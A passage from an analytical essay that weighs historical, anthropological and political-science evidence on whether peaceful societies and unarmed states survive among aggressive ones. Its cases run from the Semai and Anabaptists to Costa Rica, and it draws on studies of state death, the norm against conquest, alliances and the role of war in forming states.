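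Kelly connects the idea to how a society is organised. What he calls unsegmented societies have no clans or other groups larger than the family and the local group. Marriage joins two families and is not an exchange between larger groups. People in these societies have little reason to think of one person as standing in for another. Only 32 of the 563 societies in a standard world sample are unsegmented, but they include four of Fabbro's seven.

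If Kelly is right, these societies avoid war because they have no organisation above the band, but this also leaves them badly exposed to attack. They can't easily raise an army or threaten retaliation, so they have little choice but to leave when an aggressor arrives.

His evidence also counts against Schmookler, who traced war to farming. Kelly cites a survey by the anthropologist Carol Ember in which 64% of 31 hunter-gatherer societies went to war at least once every two years and only 10% rarely or never did. But archaeologists have found little clear evidence of war before farming, which Keeley thinks is mainly because so few early skeletons survive. He points to a cemetery in Nubia, at least 12,000 years old, where more than 40% of the 59 people had stone points in or beside their bones. If war is that old, then warless bands persisted in a world that had contained warlike ones for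 thousands of years, though nobody knows how long any particular band had been peaceful.

### The Semai

The Semai are the best-known peaceful farmers. They live in the hills of the Malay Peninsula, where slave raiders attacked them in the 19th century, killing adults and carrying off children. The Semai mostly fled into the forest. They could do this because they moved their fields often and unused land was plentiful, so they had less to lose by leaving than most farmers. They survived until British rule ended the raids, and they are now the largest of the peninsula's indigenous peoples.

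It isn't obvious that the Semai fled out of principle. Glowacki thinks their peacefulness owes a great deal to having stronger neighbours. The anthropologist Robert Dentan, who lived with them, met a man who mimed aiming a rifle and said that with weapons they would drive the Malays off their land. Dentan also reports that Semai had sometimes resisted by force when conditions were good, but that most thought violence was useless.

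In the 1950s the British recruited Semai as scouts against communist guerrillas. According to Keeley, the recruits were shocked to learn that soldiers had to kill people. After guerrillas killed some of their relatives, they became enthusiastic fighters, and one veteran recalled that "truly we were drunk with blood". Then they went home and resumed their old way of life. Dentan, who had published the quotation, and a colleague later wrote that other writers had made a myth of it. They argued that the Semai phrase describes feeling dazed and sickened at the sight of blood, not a lust for killing.

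On either reading, this is some evidence against Schmookler's claim that self-defence is a kind of surrender, because the scouts learned to fight and their villages stayed peaceful. But they fought for a few years in somebody else's army, and a people that had to defend its own villages for generations might well change more.

### Quakers, Amish and Hutterites

Pennsylvania was a rare case of pacifists running a government. William Penn, a Quaker, founded the colony in the 1680s, bought land by treaty from the Delaware Indians and set up no militia. For about 70 years it had no war with its Indian neighbours.

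Conditions for peace in Pennsylvania were unusually good. The Delawares wanted trade, and Britain protected the colony from other European powers. The settlers also grew in number relative to the Delawares, who gradually lost their land even while the peace held. In 1737 Penn's sons cheated them out of a large tract. The Delawares had supposedly agreed to sell as much land as a man could walk in a day and a half, and the Penns hired fast runners to measure it. When war broke out between Britain and France in the 1750s, Delaware warriors attacked the frontier. The governor declared war on them in 1756 and offered bounties for scalps, and several Quakers gave up their seats in the assembly.

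Pennsylvania therefore lost its peaceful government, but the Quakers came to little harm and stayed pacifist. The treaties failed after the colony stopped dealing honestly with the other parties, so the treaties themselves were probably not at fault.

The Amish, another pacifist group, were farming on the same frontier. In 1757 warriors surrounded the house of an Amish man named Jacob Hochstetler. According to family tradition, he kept to unconditional peace and forbade his sons to shoot. The attackers killed his wife and two of his children and took him and two sons captive. But the Amish as a whole were never in danger of extinction, because they lived in a colony with soldiers. Their population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000 now.

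The Hutterites, who hold their property in common, have depended on rulers even more. After their expulsion from Moravia in 1622, they moved through Hungary, Transylvania and Wallachia to Ukraine. Fewer than a hundred crossed the mountains into Wallachia in 1767, when their numbers were at their lowest. They left for the United States in the 1870s, when Russia was introducing conscription. In 1918 two Hutterites died after the US Army imprisoned them for refusing to serve, and most of the colonies then moved to Canada. About 400 people founded the first American colonies, and there are now around 50,000 Hutterites, so their numbers have doubled roughly every 21 years.

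If survival means leaving descendants who keep the same way of life, the Amish and Hutterites are among the most successful peoples in North America. They grew because they had large families, and outside protection kept others from stopping that growth. The Hutterites also needed somewhere else to go each time a ruler turned against them.

Glowacki lists the Amish, along with the Semai, the !Kung and several others, as "enclaved" peoples surrounded by stronger neighbours. He's right about their position, but weakness doesn't explain their pacifism very well. Amish men refused to serve in the US Army during both world wars, even though joining would have put them on the stronger side.

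### Gnadenhutten

The fate of the Moravian Delawares shows what can happen to pacifists without a protector. They were Christian converts who lived in mission villages in Ohio and stayed out of the American Revolutionary War. Neither side trusted them. In 1781 Indians allied with the British forced them to leave their villages, and by winter they were starving. Some went back to gather the corn they had left in the fields.

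In March 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen found a group of pacifist Moravian Delawares at the village of Gnadenhutten and accused them of taking part in raids. The militia voted to kill them. The prisoners asked for time to prepare and spent the night praying and singing hymns. The next morning the militiamen killed 96 people, 39 of them children, and no court ever punished anyone for it.

The Amish Hochstetlers and the Moravian Delawares both refused to fight, and they lived on the same frontier 25 years apart. The biggest difference was that the government of Pennsylvania counted the Amish as its own people, while the armed men who might have protected the Delawares came to kill them.

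The Delawares who took up arms could at least resist or escape, and no militia could have herded them into a village and voted on their fate, as one did with the converts. But they also lost most of Ohio after American troops defeated them and their allies in 1794, which suggests that numbers mattered more than pacifism in the long run. Some of the surviving converts moved to Ontario, where a Delaware community still lives at Moraviantown.

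### Neighbours who don't fight each other

Not every peaceful society is hiding or living under a state. On the upper Xingu River in Brazil, ten tribes from four language groups trade, marry and hold ceremonies together, and they don't go to war with each other. Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, call a cluster like this a peace system. They found 16 well-documented ones and compared them with 30 societies drawn at random from a standard list of 186. They then scored each case on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (strong):

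| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Values and norms against war | 3.67 | 2.84 |
| An identity shared by all the groups | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 |
| Institutions above the separate groups | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| Ways of managing conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| Values and norms in favour of war | 1.93 | 2.97 |

The differences in institutions and conflict management could be due to chance, but the others are probably real. In a machine-learning analysis, norms against war were the most useful feature for telling the two groups apart.

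The sample has a serious problem, though. The researchers searched for the peace systems but drew the other societies at random. They had also developed their list of features partly by studying the Upper Xingu tribes, the Iroquois Confederacy and the European Union. They then included these three cases in the test, although they could be expected to fit.

The top result may also be partly circular, because saying that a society has strong norms against war is close to saying that it doesn't go to war. And norms could be an effect of peace as well as a cause. Fry and colleagues accept something like this for two other features, shared identity and close trade. Where the history is known, these mostly developed after the fighting had stopped.

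The larger difficulty is that a peace system keeps peace only among its members. The five Iroquois nations ended their wars with each other but destroyed the Huron confederacy in 1649. Fry and colleagues count the United States as a peace system from 1865, although its army was then conquering the Plains Indians. They also report that a common enemy often brought these systems together. Switzerland united largely because of foreign threats, and Georgia, bordered by the Spanish and powerful Indian tribes, was one of the first states to ratify the US Constitution.

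These are real examples of peoples escaping the struggle with their neighbours by forming a league, an option that Schmookler's parable leaves out. But the league may then behave like one large aggressor, generous to its members and hostile to outsiders, which is the combination that spread in Choi and Bowles's simulation.

### How raiding stops

Glowacki, an anthropologist who has worked among East African herders, argues that peace is hard to make in a society without strong leaders because a few young men can start a war on their own. They ambush one or two people, usually get away unhurt, and come home with livestock or prestige. The victims' relatives then take revenge on whichever member of the raiders' group they can find. Because the raiders keep the gains while their whole group shares the losses, individuals keep attacking even when the group as a whole would prefer peace.

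This makes Schmookler's problem look even worse, since a single hothead can do what Schmookler thought required an aggressive tribe. But a group has much more control over its own hotheads than over its neighbours. When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned an attack, the older men beat them with sticks until they gave it up. Other societies pay compensation for a killing, and some have executed one of their own members to show they disapproved of what he did.

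Such arrangements break down easily. In August 2011 the Daasanach and the neighbouring Hamar held a peace ceremony at which elders hung sheep fat around each other's necks. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man at a water hole where the two groups were watering their cattle together. A week later five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder.

Outsiders have often ended cycles of violence quickly. The Waorani of Ecuador had one of the highest rates of killing ever recorded, but one band gave up raiding within months of missionaries arriving. The Enga of New Guinea stopped fighting soon after Australian officials came, because they didn't want to lose access to steel axes and other goods. Many people in such societies had wanted to stop for years but couldn't trust their enemies to stop too.

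These cases are strong evidence against the idea that aggressors stay aggressive unless somebody defeats them. They give less reason to think that peoples can give up aggression without outside help. The colonial governments that brought peace had plenty of force behind them, and they also took land and spread disease.

Thirty commentaries appeared with Glowacki's article. Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, object that his analysis leaves out the option of doing nothing, which they think people usually choose towards other groups. That may well be true of most people, but Glowacki's argument requires only a few who choose differently. Another objection is that customs which honour warriors and demand revenge are themselves inventions, so a society might make peace just by dropping them. This is probably hard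 to do while the neighbours keep theirs. *The roots of peace* (2024), another commentary, notes that other animals also gather peacefully when resources aren't worth defending. It suggests that the human capacity for peace may come from living in societies with several levels, such as families within bands, and from a psychology shaped by exchanges within groups.

In his response, Glowacki says that most commentators were sympathetic but that many thought peace had older origins. He still doubts that peace existed much before 100,000 years ago. He defines peace strictly, as harmonious relations that don't depend on the threat of violence. By that definition, deterrence doesn't produce peace, and many countries described as at peace today would not qualify.

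### Which cases people remember

Suppose enemies destroyed ten of 50 peaceful communities. Chroniclers recorded all ten of these but only ten of the 40 that survived. Anyone reading the chronicles would conclude that half of all peaceful communities come to a violent end. An anthropologist who visited later would meet only the survivors and might conclude that peacefulness is quite safe.

Writers on pacifism often generalize from too few cases. Those who think it is fatal cite the Moriori and Gnadenhutten, while those who admire it keep citing the same few societies. Kelly remarks that Fabbro had rounded up "the usual suspects". Hardly anybody cites the disappearance of warlike peoples, such as the Huron and many New Guinea groups, as evidence that being warlike is dangerous.

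Archaeologists have the same dispute. Keeley complains that they left signs of violence out of their summaries. He estimated from nine excavated cases that war caused between 7% and 40% of prehistoric deaths. *Pinker's List* (2013), a critique of such estimates, notes that a lot of later theory relies on a single graph of these figures. Nine cases are a very small sample of all prehistory, especially if sites full of arrowheads attract more attention than ordinary cemeteries.

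A better method would be to choose a group of communities at the start and follow all of them. The history of the Anabaptists, a 16th-century movement, allows something close to this. Rulers across Europe persecuted them and executed many who had never hurt anyone. Most Anabaptists refused to fight back, but in 1534 a militant branch seized the German city of Münster, expelled those who would not join and crowned a king. The bishop's army retook the city in 1535 and killed most of the defenders, and the militant branch soon died out. The pacifists kept moving, and their descendants, including the Amish and Hutterites, survive today. Because the militants had seized power as well as defended themselves, the comparison is better evidence about aggression by the weak than about self-defence.

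## States: conquest, alliances and countries without armies

The history of states allows a fuller test than that of the Anabaptists, because a researcher can list every country that existed on a certain date and find out what happened to each. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal did this in *State Death* (2007), starting with the map of 1816. Nearly half the countries on it no longer exist.

By Fazal's definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Its people may all survive. Bavaria, for instance, gave up its independence when it joined the German Empire in 1871, but the Bavarians survived as a people. Fazal counted 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000, and 50 of those deaths were violent.

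Most violent state deaths happened by 1945. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, finds that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were only about a third as many states as now. The same risk per state today would eliminate about one country a year. Around half of the states that died violently later came back, as Poland did in 1918 after disappearing in 1795. States were more likely to return if their people had resisted.

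These lists may well leave out many victims. *Before Colonization*, a review in the Asian Review of Books of a book on non-Western states in the 19th century, mentions a great many states that died, from Fiji to Korea.

The figures can test whether strength keeps a state alive, but they can't test the pessimistic argument directly, because nobody has sorted all these states into peaceful and aggressive ones. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a weak relationship between power and survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, counted any state-like body that controlled a populated territory, including those that no other country recognised, and found that strength was unrelated to death. States that won their conflicts didn't last longer either. Losing was still dangerous, according to a review by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch.

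This seems to count against Schmookler's expectation that selection favours the powerful. One possible explanation is that strong states take bigger risks and make stronger enemies. Another is that the records only begin in 1816. Rulers had been conquering their neighbours for thousands of years by then, so the states that were easiest to conquer may already have disappeared.

### Caught between rivals

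A state's location predicted its death better than its power did. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining models, except that the state that dies is a third party.

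Suppose two rivals each value an independent buffer state at 3, occupying it at 2, and losing it to the other side at −5. If a rival thinks there is a probability q that the other will move first, leaving the buffer alone is worth 3 − 8q on average. Occupying it is better once q exceeds 1/8, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough to make a rival occupy a state that both would prefer to keep independent.

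This calculation depends on the buffer's ability to resist, not on its peacefulness. If resistance reduced the value of occupying the buffer from 2 to −1, the suspicion needed to justify occupying it would rise from 1/8 to 1/2.

The standard example of state death is Poland, which Austria, Prussia and Russia divided among themselves in the 18th century. Fazal also counts Paraguay as a state death in 1870, after it lost a war to Argentina and Brazil. Paraguay had started the fighting by attacking Brazil in 1864, so it was not a peaceful victim.

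A chapter of Lemke's *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) strongly supports the finding about buffers. Lemke checked whether territorial disputes might explain both why a state lay between rivals and why it died, and found that they didn't. Buffers also lost more of their wars, which contributed to their deaths.

### Did a rule end conquest?

After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that no state may take another's territory by force. The United Nations Charter contains this norm, and the United States did the most to promote it. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) traces the principle to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a tool of policy. Fazal accepts that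 nuclear weapons and growing trade also helped.

Governments still wanted to control their neighbours, but they more often replaced the rulers and left the borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although both countries continued to exist. Secure borders also did some harm. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on plundering his country partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend it.

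If the norm against conquest has been the main protection for weak states, it is the best evidence against Schmookler's fourth premise, that no population can opt out. In that case, states would have built something like the order he called for without a world government.

Lemke doubts that a norm against conquest has helped states survive. Another chapter of his book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), looks only at the developing world. After 1945, unrecognised states there died less often than before, but recognised states did not. A norm about relations between recognised states should have had the opposite effect. However, Lemke also counts a state as dead if rebels who hold territory replace its government. Gleditsch calls this definition unconventional, and because of it Lemke's results cover a good deal besides conquest by foreigners.

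The norm may also be older and less generous than its supporters think. Goettlich (2025) points out in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European empires took no colonial territory from each other between 1815 and 1914, even though they fought 18 wars within Europe. They respected each other's colonial borders while conquering the people who lived inside them, whom they called uncivilised. In 1914, even as Germany was invading Belgium, the Belgian government at first ordered its forces in Africa not to attack the neighbouring German colonies.

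That arrangement resembles the peace systems of the Upper Xingu and the Iroquois, which protected only their members. Goettlich expects states to change how they apply today's norm, and considers this more likely than its complete disappearance. This isn't very reassuring for small peaceful countries, because the norm could survive but protect fewer countries.

### Small seizures

The political scientist Dan Altman raises a different objection, that conquest never ended. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he agrees that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area and hope that no war follows, which is called a fait accompli.

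The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes Altman's count of 112 such grabs between 1918 and 2016. Only 13 public threats led a state to give up land in that period. Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

Altman argues that states have become reluctant to risk war and that the decline of large conquests is a result of this. If they were obeying a norm about territory, small seizures should have declined as well. I find no reason to

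 think that the two explanations exclude each other, since fear of punishment is one of the things that keeps a norm alive. But a norm that stops only the seizures likely to start a war is weaker than the one Fazal describes.

Attackers tend to choose places with few people and no garrison, so an undefended border area is more at risk than a defended one, as deterrence theory predicts.

Real seizures of territory often don't fit Fearon's model of concessions, in which an aggressor keeps taking more because each gain makes the next one easier. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the value of the land usually can't explain these seizures. They argue that states often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that officers trying to advance their careers are often behind it. A state that loses an empty island this way has suffered an injustice, but it won't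 necessarily be destroyed.

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and Fazal thinks the weak response probably emboldened Vladimir Putin to invade the whole country in 2022. Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but the assurances did not include a promise to fight for it. Ukraine survived the first assault because its army fought far better than Putin expected and other countries sent weapons. At the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of the country, and Ukraine still governed the rest.

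Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, worries more about small conquests than about further attempts to take whole countries. When Azerbaijan took over Nagorno-Karabakh, an unrecognised Armenian state, in 2023, hardly any outsiders responded. Fazal also notes that Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire territory such as Greenland. Hathaway and Shapiro see such threats as part of the collapse of the norm against conquest. But Russia still claims that Ukraine isn't a real state, and Fazal takes excuses like this as a sign that the norm has some force left.

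### Do allies deter attackers?

Schmookler's tribes each face the aggressor alone, but real states can form alliances. In 2003, Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, found that states were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if their own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral.

*Defense Pacts* (Johnson and Leeds, 2011) examined defence agreements around the world from 1816 to 2001. Countries in these agreements were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second result suggests that countries can combine for defence without becoming aggressors.

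Some allies deter better than others. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that potential attackers were 31% less likely to start a dispute with a state whose allies had close ties to it and similar foreign policies than with one whose allies were average in this respect. This held even when the target was fairly weak compared with the attacker. Leeds suggests that attackers find it easier to believe that a close friend will fight.

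All these findings are hard to interpret because states don't sign treaties at random. Suppose 100 states border an aggressor, and each has a 20% chance of being attacked in a decade if it is alone and a 10% chance if it has an ally. Another 100 are far away and have a 2% chance with or without an ally. If only the endangered states sign treaties, 10% of the allied states and 2% of the others are attacked, so alliances look harmful even though they halve the danger. If cautious protectors sign only with the remote states, 2% of the allied states and 20% of the others are attacked, so alliances look very effective even though they prevented no attacks.

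Attackers also choose their targets. Russia invaded Ukraine, which was not in NATO, but has not invaded Estonia, which is a member. That may be because NATO deters Russia, or because Russia wanted Ukraine more. Researchers can adjust for distance and military strength, but they can't observe how badly an attacker wants a particular piece of land.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argued from similar data that defensive alliances provoke conflict. Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their own result holds under many of the changes these critics made to the method. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalysed both sets of data and suggests that each side is partly right. Alliances seemed to deter when the two countries in a potential conflict had a recent history of conflict or alliances, and to provoke when they had neither. If so, a pact is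 most useful to a country that already knows who its enemy is, and a peaceful country with no quarrels might do better without one.

### Costa Rica

In December 1948 José Figueres, who had just won a short civil war in Costa Rica, abolished the small army he had defeated, and the constitution of 1949 banned a permanent one. The constitution still allows the country to raise troops for its own defence, so Costa Rica's commitment to peace is conditional, unlike the law the Moriori kept.

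Within days of the new policy, exiled opponents of Figueres crossed the border with help from Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under a new treaty that promised mutual defence. The organisation sent investigators, and the two governments signed a friendship pact in 1949. In January 1955 another force invaded from Nicaragua. The organisation sent observers, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Costa Rican police and volunteers did the fighting on the ground, and the invasion soon collapsed.

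The third case was the sort of seizure Altman describes. In 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers moved onto about three square kilometres of uninhabited wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River. Costa Rica took the matter to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2015 that the land was Costa Rican. The court later ordered Nicaragua to pay about $379,000 in compensation, which it did. Costa Rica recovered the land without an army, although the lack of one may have made the land easier to take.

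Costa Rica has stayed independent without an army for more than 75 years beside a neighbour that repeatedly tested it, but it always had some protection from outside powers. Such protection depends on the protector's goodwill. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, another small country in the region, and Guatemala's army did little to stop it.

The pessimistic argument covers only the risks of being unarmed, but an army can also endanger the people it is supposed to protect. In the civil war that began in Guatemala in 1960, around 200,000 people died, and the army and its allies killed most of them. Costa Rica, which has no army, has had no civil war or military coup since 1948.

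### Peacefulness without a protector

About twenty countries have no army today, and nobody has annexed any of them since 1945. To show that peacefulness alone can keep a state safe, though, such a country would also need something worth taking, a neighbour able and willing to take it, and no protector. None clearly meets all these conditions. Many are remote islands, and several have a larger country that handles their defence.

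Liechtenstein comes closest to showing that an unarmed country can survive beside an aggressive one. It abolished its army in 1868 and stayed independent through both world wars, even after Nazi Germany annexed neighbouring Austria. But it is tiny and mountainous and has close ties to Switzerland, so conquering it would have brought Germany very little.

Iceland was strategically valuable, neutral and without an army when British troops landed in May 1940 to keep Germany from getting there first. Britain didn't see Iceland as a threat, but Iceland was in the position of a buffer state, and its peacefulness couldn't reassure Britain about what Germany might do. The occupiers met no armed resistance. Iceland became a republic in 1944 and later joined NATO, still without an army.

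Since 1945 it has been even harder to test whether peacefulness alone protects a country, because the norm against conquest has given every recognised state some protection. An unarmed country that survives may owe this to its own reputation, to the norm, or to the states that enforce the norm. No government could therefore point to a good precedent for relying on peacefulness alone, although the lack of a clear case doesn't prove that peacefulness gives no protection.

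### How war made states larger

The strongest evidence for Schmookler's view comes from before Fazal's records begin. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that war was a main reason small societies gave way to large states. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide and simulated their history from 1500 BC to AD 1500.

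Each farming square begins as an independent community that can attack its neighbours. Communities may have customs and institutions that help large numbers of people cooperate. These take resources to maintain and tend to disappear, but they make a society stronger in war. Mountains also help defenders. A society that wins takes over the losing square and may impose its own institutions there, which becomes more likely as military technology, based on horses, spreads outwards from the steppe.

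The simulation, which includes the absorption Schmookler described, accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16%.

A model can fit history for the wrong reasons, so Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared rival explanations in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to test 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination included more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. They checked whether each factor came before growth, which makes it less likely that cavalry is linked to large states only because those states could afford more horses.

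Critics have attacked the Seshat database. An earlier paper based on it claimed that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies became large. In 2021 Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that the belief was absent, and the original team retracted the paper. Historians also complained about how the project coded particular societies. Weapons leave better traces than beliefs do, so the findings about war may be more reliable, but they also depend on judgements about how to code incomplete evidence.

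Iron and cavalry also spread across Eurasia in roughly the same centuries, along with trade, writing and new crops. Their effects are hard to separate where neighbouring societies acquired several of them together. The Incas built a very large empire without iron or horses, so neither was essential.

Even if Turchin is right about war, his results concern the size and organisation of societies. Every community in the 2013 simulation is willing to attack its neighbours from the start, so the simulation can't show that aggressive societies replace peaceful ones. The communities whose members cooperate best with each other win, which fits Kropotkin's argument as well as Schmookler's. A world of large states may have more powerful armies but fewer borders to fight over.

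States that grew through war can also stop attacking. Sweden fought its neighbours repeatedly in the 17th century and built an empire around the Baltic. It has not fought any of them since 1814, although it kept a substantial army for most of that time. It stayed out of the Second World War partly by making concessions, including letting German troops cross its territory by rail. Competition had made Sweden a well-organised military state, as Schmookler would expect, but for two centuries it used that strength mainly to deter attack.
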